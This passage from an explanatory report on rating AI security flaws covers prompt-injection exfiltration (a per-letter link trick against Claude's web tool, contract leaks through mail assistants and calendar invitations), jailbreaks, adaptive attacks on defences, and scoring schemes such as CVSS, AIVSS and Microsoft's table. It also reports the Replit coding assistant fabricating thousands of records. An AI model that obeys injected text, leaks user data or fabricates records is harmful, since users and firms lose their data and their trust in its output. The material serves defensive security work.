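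A new attack with no known victims can test this division of labour. Claude's chat product has a tool for opening web pages, and Anthropic had limited which addresses the tool could open so that an injection couldn't make Claude build an address containing stolen data. But the tool could follow links on pages it had already opened. The researcher Ayush Paul built a site with a link for each letter of the alphabet and text telling Claude to find the user's profile by spelling out the user's name with those links. Willison describes how Paul had extracted a user's name, home city and employer this way by July 2026.

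Research shows that this attack can expose at least a few personal details. The same method could expose longer secrets, but it would need many links. The lack of incidents means little, since Paul's site showed the bait only to Claude, and a criminal could hide an attack in the same way. A firm with a similar assistant can still decide what to do without an incident count, by checking whether its assistant holds private data and can follow links on pages it has opened. If it does both, the firm should block the links, as Anthropic did. If it does neither, there is nothing to fix.

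A common but little-studied failure needs different evidence. Suppose a law firm's agent updates its case calendar from court documents and sometimes enters a wrong deadline. Published benchmarks measure other tasks, and public databases are unlikely to contain many errors from private calendars. The firm can instead check a random sample of 300 of the agent's changes. If it finds 6 errors, the error rate is 2%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.7 to 4.3%. At 50 changes a week, that is about one wrong deadline a week.

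Published cases can still help a firm judge severity. In the Replit accident described earlier, the coding assistant also made up thousands of records, according to Help Net Security. A firm that has only considered its agent getting a single date wrong should therefore check whether the agent could overwrite the whole calendar.

The division works reasonably well in both cases, but it is less clear in the second, because the firm's own logs are both field evidence and knowledge of its system. They are also better evidence of frequency than any public database. The method is weakest for attacks that are rare, hard to notice and aimed at a particular firm. Logs and incident reports may both contain no trace of these attacks, leaving the team little choice but to rely on the worst outcome its system allows.

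### One queue, ordered twice

Suppose the same law firm has four open findings:

- **Mail injection:** hidden text in a message makes the sending version of the mail assistant forward client contracts without a click.
- **Calendar agent:** the agent enters about one wrong deadline a week, and the firm keeps no record of the old dates.
- **Serving library:** the software that runs the firm's models has a flaw that lets anyone with an ordinary account read files on the server, including logged client mail. Its CVSS score is 6.5.
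- **Jailbreak:** a visitor can make the chatbot on the firm's website produce offensive text. The chatbot has no tools and no private data.

The table gives the order by severity alone, then the order after the firm considers exposure and field evidence. The outcomes come from CERT/CC's draft, with the mail assistant and the calendar agent treated as specialists and the chatbot as a copilot. The library gets the mail assistant's level because it serves that agent. Damage is significant for every finding except the jailbreak, where it is contained.

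| Finding | Place by severity | Exposure | Field evidence | Draft outcome | New place |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mail injection | 1 (Critical) | Anyone can send a message | Similar attacks demonstrated, no known victims | Out-of-Cycle | 3 |
| Calendar agent | 2 (High) | Every case the firm handles | One error a week | Scheduled or Immediate | 2 |
| Serving library | 3 (Medium) | Server on the public internet | In KEV | Immediate | 1 |
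| Jailbreak | 4 (Low) | Public, but nothing to steal | Visitors already use it | Out-of-Cycle | 4 |

The library moves from third to first because attackers are already using the flaw and can reach the server. About a quarter of the attacked flaws in Jacobs's data scored below 7, so a Medium score is no reason to doubt this. The firm should install the update or take the server offline the same day. It should also look for signs of an earlier break-in, as CISA requires of agencies in some cases, because an update won't undo a theft that has already happened. If the server were reachable only from inside the office, the library could reasonably drop to third.

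The calendar agent stays second, although the draft table doesn't suit it well. Read literally, the table gives it "none known" and Scheduled, because no attacker is involved. But the failure happens every week, and an attack that frequent would count as active and get Immediate. Treating the failure as active makes more sense, because a client who loses an appeal is harmed just as much without an attacker. The agent still comes after the library because there are usually some days to correct a wrong deadline, but no time to correct a theft of mail.

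The injection drops from first to third only because nobody is known to have used such an attack. This is the least certain judgement in the queue, since a theft through a hosted assistant could go unseen, as with ZombieAgent. A firm with an obvious enemy, such as an opponent in a large lawsuit, might put the injection second or even first.

The time a fix takes also changes the order. Switching off unrequested sending takes a few minutes and closes the route, so somebody should do it straight away while a colleague prepares the library update.

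The jailbreak stays last because it is less severe than the injection. The draft table gives both the same outcome because visitors are already using the jailbreak. They may succeed every day, but each success produces only unpleasant text that the visitor asked for. The firm would have to reconsider if it gave the chatbot access to client files.

### When there is no patch

Only the serving library has a fix that removes the flaw. For the other three, the firm must restrict what the system can do, require approval, accept the risk or withdraw the feature.

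Restricting permissions is usually the best option, because it limits the damage even when an attack succeeds. OpenAI's Lockdown Mode for ChatGPT, which Willison covered in June, restricts outgoing network requests that could carry stolen data. Injections can still reach the model and distort its answers. The mode makes ChatGPT less useful, so OpenAI's security chief, Dane Stuckey, recommends it for people at elevated risk. A firm can also set permissions for individual actions as well as for whole accounts. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) warns that a valid credential may let an agent into a system without establishing which actions it is authorised to take there. The calendar agent, for instance, could be allowed to add deadlines but not to change existing ones.

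Human approval is a weaker safeguard than it sounds. In a test described in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 1,053 paid testers used a coding agent that asked permission for its actions, and at one point a clearly dangerous command replaced a normal one. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Auto Mode, the automated check mentioned earlier, blocked 89% of the same commands. People caught only 6 that it missed, so using both would have stopped 943 commands instead of 937.

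Anthropic sells the automated check, and clicking through approval prompts in a coding session is different from approving a letter to a client. Still, the result counts against Meta's rule, which relies on human approval when an agent needs all three capabilities. The law firm would do better to ask for approval only when a message goes to a new recipient, so that requests stay rare enough for people to read.

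Automated checks can also fail when attackers adapt to them. *The Attacker Moves Second*, a 2025 paper summarised by Willison, tested 12 published defences against injections and jailbreaks, adapting its attacks along the way. Its 14 authors include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The attacks got past most of the defences more than 90% of the time, although most of the defences were originally reported to keep attack success rates near zero. Newer checks do better. Trajectory Labs, commissioned by Anthropic, made 720 injection attempts against Claude models in Auto Mode, and none succeeded. Willison wants more independent confirmation, and doubts that any such check could catch an attack hidden in a software package that the agent has an ordinary reason to install. A good filter can therefore lower a firm's estimate of how likely an attack is to succeed, but not the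 attack's severity rating.

Accepting a risk can be sensible when the harm is small or a remedy costs more than it saves. Google temporarily accepted two risks in Antigravity, its coding tool. In November 2025 it listed data theft and code execution through injection as known issues, so it paid no bounties for reporting them while it worked on fixes. This also exposed Antigravity's users, who may not have read the list. Willison advises people who use such tools to give them only credentials for test accounts with strict spending limits, which caps the loss if somebody steals the credentials.

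Withdrawing a feature makes sense when it is worth less than the trouble it causes, which can be the case even when the flaw is rated Low. In January 2024 the delivery company DPD switched off its customer service chatbot after customers got it to swear at them. The same flaw is last in the law firm's queue, but if few visitors use the firm's chatbot, removing it may take less work than trying to stop it from swearing.

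## How are ratings revised as attacks and systems change?

The law firm's order of work may no longer be right if the firm gives its chatbot access to client files, or if a researcher publishes a new attack on the firm's mail assistant. Few teams have time to re-rate everything each week, so they need to decide in advance which events should prompt them to review a rating.

### Events that reopen a rating

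OWASP tells AIVSS users to reassess an agent after material changes to its design, after significant changes in the threats it faces, and on a regular schedule, such as quarterly or yearly. The design and threat changes include several kinds of events, which affect different parts of a rating.

| Event | What to check again | Example |
|---|---|---|
| New attack technique | Likelihood, and severity if attackers can now reach more | ZombieAgent's variants that stayed in ChatGPT's memory |
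| Evidence of exploitation | Likelihood | CISA's listing of a LiteLLM flaw as exploited |
| New model version | Likelihood of both injection and false output | The move from Claude Opus 4.8 to Opus 5 |
| New tool, permission or data source | Severity and exposure | A mail assistant that gains the ability to send |
| Failed defence | Likelihood, and severity if the defence limited the damage | ZombieAgent's way around OpenAI's restriction on web addresses |

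A new model can lower one risk and raise another. Opus 5 resisted injections better than Opus 4.8 but gave false answers at a higher rate on the Omniscience benchmark. A firm that upgraded for better protection against injection would therefore also need to recheck the accuracy of its summaries.

Scheduled reviews are still necessary because a vendor can change a hosted model or add a feature without the customer doing anything.

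### How one permission changes a rating

Suppose a firm runs the search version of the mail assistant, in which an injected email can bring contract details into the owner's summary but can't send them to the attacker. The firm then lets the assistant create calendar events so it can add meetings that people propose by email.

Many calendar programs email each guest of an event an invitation that includes the event's description. The same injected email could now make the assistant create an event with the contract details in the description and the attacker as a guest.

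The finding's rating rises because the attacker now receives the contracts without a click, even though the attack isn't new and the model is no easier to fool. The finding probably had no separate level in Microsoft's table before, and it is now Critical. Under CVSS 3.1, with Scope Unchanged and a Low loss of integrity, the score rises from 5.3 to 8.2 because the confidentiality loss goes from None to High.

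A team using AIVSS could miss most of this change if it treated the calendar as a small addition, raising the tools factor by 0.5 and leaving the CVSS score unchanged. For a flaw with a CVSS score of 5.3 and a proof of concept, that raises the AIVSS rating by only about 0.2 points. The team also has to redo the CVSS score, because the permission changed what an attacker can take. If the firm then blocks outside guests, the old rating applies again.

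### Should a rating rise when an exploit appears?

Red Hat rates the flaw and ignores the current threat level, so its rating stays the same when somebody releases an exploit, even if no fix is available yet. AIVSS raises the score when an exploit is released. In version 0.5, OWASP argued that a score should reflect both how bad a flaw could be and "how likely it is to be exploited right now".

Fixed ratings are easier to build rules on. If a contract gives a supplier seven days to fix Critical flaws and ratings change with the threat, a blog post could raise a flaw to Critical and start that deadline. Fixed ratings also avoid counting exploitation twice in SSVC, where analysts assess separately whether attackers are using a flaw.

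The best argument for adjusting the score is that many teams sort by one number alone. Sorting the law firm's queue only by fixed ratings would have left the serving library third, although attackers were already exploiting it.

AIVSS is poorly designed for revising ratings as attacks change, because its score barely rises when attackers start using a published exploit. Adjusted scores also go out of date. A score copied into a spreadsheet in March won't reflect attacks that begin in April.

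It is better to keep a flaw's severity fixed and record the threat separately, with a date. CVSS 4.0 allows this because it puts exploit maturity in a separate group of threat metrics. A team can then move a flaw up or down the queue without changing its severity.

An exploit can still show that the original rating was wrong. If an analyst rated an injection Important because they believed it needed a user's click, and a published exploit works without one, the flaw should have been rated Critical from the start. Correcting the rating seems compatible with Red Hat's policy, which bases ratings on a technical analysis of the flaw.

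### Microsoft's table from 2019 to 2026

The grading tables change too. Marshall, Parikh and colleagues (2019) wrote an early guide for Microsoft staff who sort reports about machine learning. It describes nine threats, including data poisoning and model stealing, but not prompt injection. The closest threat it lists is "neural net reprogramming", in which a crafted query makes a system perform a task its creator did not intend.

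In August 2023, Microsoft announced a table of severity levels for AI flaws. *Updating our Vulnerability Severity Classification for AI Systems* describes that first version, but the table had changed considerably by June 2026.

| Subject | August 2023 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Injection | Called "command injection"; more severe if other users see the altered response or it affects decisions about them | Called "prompt injection"; severity depends on data theft, privileged actions and clicks |
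| Poisoning | Covered by a "model manipulation" category | No category |
| Extracting a system prompt | A vulnerability, rated by the prompt's sensitivity | Not a vulnerability |
| Harmful content | No categories | Eleven categories without severity levels |

Microsoft dropped model manipulation and added the content categories sometime between August 2023 and June 2026. The table has no change history, so a customer can't tell from it when a rule changed. One of its column headings still refers to the data classification of system prompts, although Microsoft no longer counts extracting them as a vulnerability.

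Microsoft may still rate poisoning even though it dropped the category for it. The company reserves the right to classify flaws that the table doesn't cover, and in 2023 it already placed direct changes to a model's stored weights under an older category, Tampering. But researchers who find poisoned training data can no longer use this table to look up how Microsoft would rate it.

Under the 2023 rule, an injected email that made a fraudulent invoice look approved in the summary-only mail assistant would have received a higher severity rating, because the altered summary reached another user. The new rule gives this attack no separate severity level, although neither the assistant nor the attack has changed. It suits agents better, since stolen data and unauthorised actions are usually worse than a false summary, but it gives less guidance on products that only output text.

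### What OWASP added and dropped

OWASP first released its list for language-model applications in 2023. According to Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10*, the 2025 edition dropped model theft and added system prompt leakage and weaknesses in vector databases. The 2026 edition kept all ten categories but changed the positions of eight. It also renamed system prompt leakage "hidden context exposure" and widened it to cover any text that users aren't meant to see.

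Microsoft made the opposite choice on both subjects. It still rates theft of a confidential model as Critical, and it stopped treating system prompt extraction as a vulnerability. The two organisations have different purposes. OWASP writes for application developers, many of whom rent a model and so have no weights to steal, but may put something secret in a prompt. Microsoft has its own models to protect. The removal of a threat from one list is therefore weak evidence that it has become less severe.

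An entry's number in the OWASP list is its rank, so the same number can refer to a different threat in a new edition. Number 6 was excessive agency in the 2025 edition and is unbounded consumption in the 2026 edition. A firm that recorded a finding only as "OWASP number 6" could later look up the wrong threat.

In December 2025, OWASP (2025) added a separate top ten for agents. OWASP says in AIVSS v0.8 that it derived this list from the core risks in AIVSS, and that the list does not independently validate them.

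### The same scenarios under two versions of AIVSS

OWASP published AIVSS v0.5 in July 2025 and replaced it with v0.8 in March 2026, after about 1,900 comments. OWASP scored largely the same ten scenarios in both versions, and nine of them kept the same CVSS score.

| Core risk | Version 0.5 | Version 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Tool misuse | 8.7 (High) | 9.9 (Critical) |
| Access control violation | 7.6 (High) | 9.7 (Critical) |
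| Orchestration and multi-agent exploitation | 7.2 (High) | 10.0 (Critical) |
| Cascading failures | 7.1 (High) | 9.4 (Critical) |
| Identity impersonation | 6.3 (Medium) | 9.3 (Critical) |
| Insecure critical systems interaction | 5.8 (Medium) | 9.2 (Critical) |
| Memory and context manipulation | 5.7 (Medium) | 8.9 (High) |
| Supply chain | 5.0 (Medium) | 9.7 (Critical) |
| Untraceability | 4.8 (Medium) | 8.3 (High) |
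| Goal and instruction manipulation | 3.0 (Low) | 7.1 (High) |

All ten scenarios moved up at least one severity band, and four moved up two. In version 0.5, OWASP had recommended using the scores as a baseline for tracking security over time. But a firm that updated its scores in March would have seen its agents rated far more dangerous, even if the agents themselves had not changed.

The supply chain scenario, in which a compromised library takes over the agent's host, rose the most. OWASP changed both the formula and the factor scores, and their effects can be separated:

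- old formula, old factor sum of 1.0: 5.0
- old formula, new factor sum of 6.5: 7.7
- new formula, old factor sum of 1.0: 9.4
- new formula, new factor sum of 6.5: 9.7

Most of the rise comes from the new formula. The old one was an average, so a very severe flaw could score only Medium if the agent had few relevant capabilities. OWASP defended that result at the time, arguing that the agent was only the victim of a conventional software flaw. It added that the score could change dramatically if real supply chain attacks exploited agents' capabilities.

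The LiteLLM attack can't be the reason for the new score, because OWASP announced version 0.8 five days before the attack. The new rating is still an improvement, since Medium was too low for a flaw that gives an attacker complete control of a machine, regardless of what the agent on it can do. The increase for goal manipulation is harder to defend, because the scenario is still an assistant that gives inaccurate answers.

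OWASP also gave the state of exploitation more influence on the score. Under the values suggested in version 0.5, a flaw with a CVSS score of 6.0 and a factor sum of 7 scored about 0.6 points higher with "active attacks" than with "no known exploit". The difference is now 1.4 points.

### How long do new attacks take to reach the lists?

Microsoft cites research for each type of attack in its table, which allows a rough estimate of the delay.

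| Attack | Earliest research Microsoft cites | Microsoft guidance that covers it | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small changes that make a model misjudge an input | 2013 | November 2019 | About six years |
| Inferring private details of training records | 2014 | November 2019 | About five years |
| Prompt injection | 2023 | August 2023 | Less than eight months |

The delays seem to have become much shorter, but three cases are too few to establish a trend. The first two delays also depend on when Microsoft began writing guidance of this kind. People were already discussing prompt injection in 2022, so the delay for that attack was probably closer to a year.

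OWASP's list can take longer to include new attacks. The 2025 edition came out in November 2024 and the next one in August 2026, so a technique that appeared just after the November release would have been missing from the list for 21 months. A team that re-rates its products only when a new edition appears will be late to account for most new attacks.

### The national database now analyses fewer flaws

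NIST previously aimed to analyse every CVE in the National Vulnerability Database (NVD), adding details such as a severity score and a list of affected products. Its staff processed nearly 42,000 CVEs in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year. But submissions in the first three months of 2026 were nearly a third higher than in the same period of 2025, and on April 15 NIST began analysing only the CVEs it considers a priority.

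Help Net Security's *NIST admits defeat on NVD backlog* (2026) names three groups of flaws that NIST prioritizes: those in CISA's catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities, those in software the US federal government uses, and those in critical software such as operating systems, container environments and identity management systems. NIST still lists other CVEs but gives them the lowest priority. It acknowledges that its criteria may miss some high-impact flaws.

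AI libraries don't seem to have a group of their own. A flaw in one would qualify for NIST's analysis mainly if a federal agency used the library or attackers had already exploited the flaw. In the second case, the analysis would come too late to warn the first victims.

Losing the product list may matter more than losing the score. Security scanners can use these lists to match a flaw to installed software, so a scanner that relies only on the NVD could miss a vulnerable AI library. If the organisation that submitted the CVE gave no score either, a filter that shows only flaws scored 7 or higher would hide it. Teams should treat the severity of an unscored flaw as unknown rather than low.

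NIST used to reanalyse every CVE modified after its first analysis, but now does so only when it knows of a change that materially affects its own entry. It has also set aside unanalysed CVEs published before March 1, 2026, and will return to them as resources allow. Users can email NIST to request an analysis, but for an AI library, the maintainers' advisories are now usually the better place to look for changes.

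### How news of attacks reaches a rating team

Advisories cover flaws in particular products. For new kinds of attack, a team can follow ATLAS, a catalogue of attack techniques against AI systems and case studies of their use. The US non-profit MITRE runs ATLAS and updates it without waiting for a yearly edition. In autumn 2025, about two months before OWASP released its list for agents, MITRE added the catalogue's first 14 techniques and sub-techniques aimed at agents, which it developed with the security company Zenity. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) lists several, including stealing credentials from an agent's configuration and sending data out through an agent's tools.

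In February, MITRE (2026) investigated attacks on OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can act without continuous human oversight. It mapped the attacks to ATLAS and looked for "chokepoint" techniques that attackers depend on. Identifying these techniques is useful for re-rating, because a defence against one could lower the likelihood of several attacks at once. MITRE's older catalogue of conventional attacks, ATT&CK, now covers AI too. MITRE's *Updates* (2026) describes an October release that added AI-related techniques and an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government infrastructure.

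A new entry in ATLAS is a reason to check a product, but it doesn't show how severe the attack would be against that product. MITRE has added a filter for the maturity of each technique, which should help teams separate attacks seen in use from those researchers have only demonstrated.

In May, MITRE (2026) also described scripts that carry out prompt injections against an organisation's chatbot and let the tester choose the model. MITRE plans to release the code publicly. A firm could then run the same attacks before and after a model update, which would give it a better basis for revising likelihood than the vendor's published averages.

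Incident sharing is less developed. Public databases can alert a team to a new kind of failure, but their entries need checking. For example, the OECD mistakenly reported ZombieAgent thefts. OWASP suggests that companies share patterns from their assessments using differential privacy, which adds random noise to data to hide each contributor's details. This could spread knowledge of common mistakes, such as giving tools too much access. It would be less useful for a new attack on one product, because its other customers need the exact details that the noise would hide.

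### A rating record that somebody can check

A record needs enough detail for another person to see why the team chose the rating and whether the reasons still apply. Here is an invented one for the calendar flaw:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Date and rater | December 1, 2026, with the analyst's name |
| Finding | A hidden instruction in an email makes the assistant send contract details in a calendar invitation |
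| System | Search version with calendar permission; exact model version and list of tools |
| Severity | Critical under Microsoft's table, with a saved copy; CVSS 3.1 score of 8.2 |
| CVSS choices | AV:N/AC:L/PR:N/UI:N/S:U/C:H/I:L/A:N |
| Reason | An outsider receives client contracts without a click |
| Evidence on likelihood | 3 successes in 200 attempts; no known attacks on this product |
| Safeguards assumed | Injection filter on; events need no approval |
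| Unknown | Whether earlier invitations went to outsiders |
| Decision | Block outside guests by December 2 |
| Reopen if | The model, tools or guest rule change, or somebody gets past the block |
| Next review | March 1, 2027 |

The number of attempts matters when the firm updates its model. Suppose the new version resists all 200 attacks. This suggests an improvement but doesn't prove one, because an unchanged attack success rate of 1.5% would produce the same result about 5% of the time, if the attempts are independent. The old model's true rate may also have been below 1.5%. An analyst who had recorded only "low likelihood" couldn't make this comparison.

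Recording the inputs also lets a firm recalculate its scores when a formula changes. AIVSS v0.5 required assessors to report the CVSS score and the factor sum beside the final number, which is enough to estimate an old finding's score under the new formula. In version 0.8, OWASP made those inputs optional. A firm that keeps only the final score can't tell whether a later rise came from a change in its product or in the formula.

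New ratings should be added below old ones instead of replacing them. If a firm had rated a malicious LiteLLM release as Critical but very unlikely in early March 2026, the attack later that month wouldn't prove that the rating was careless. A reviewer would need to see what the firm knew at the time, including whether it had checked that its installations were pinned to a specific version.
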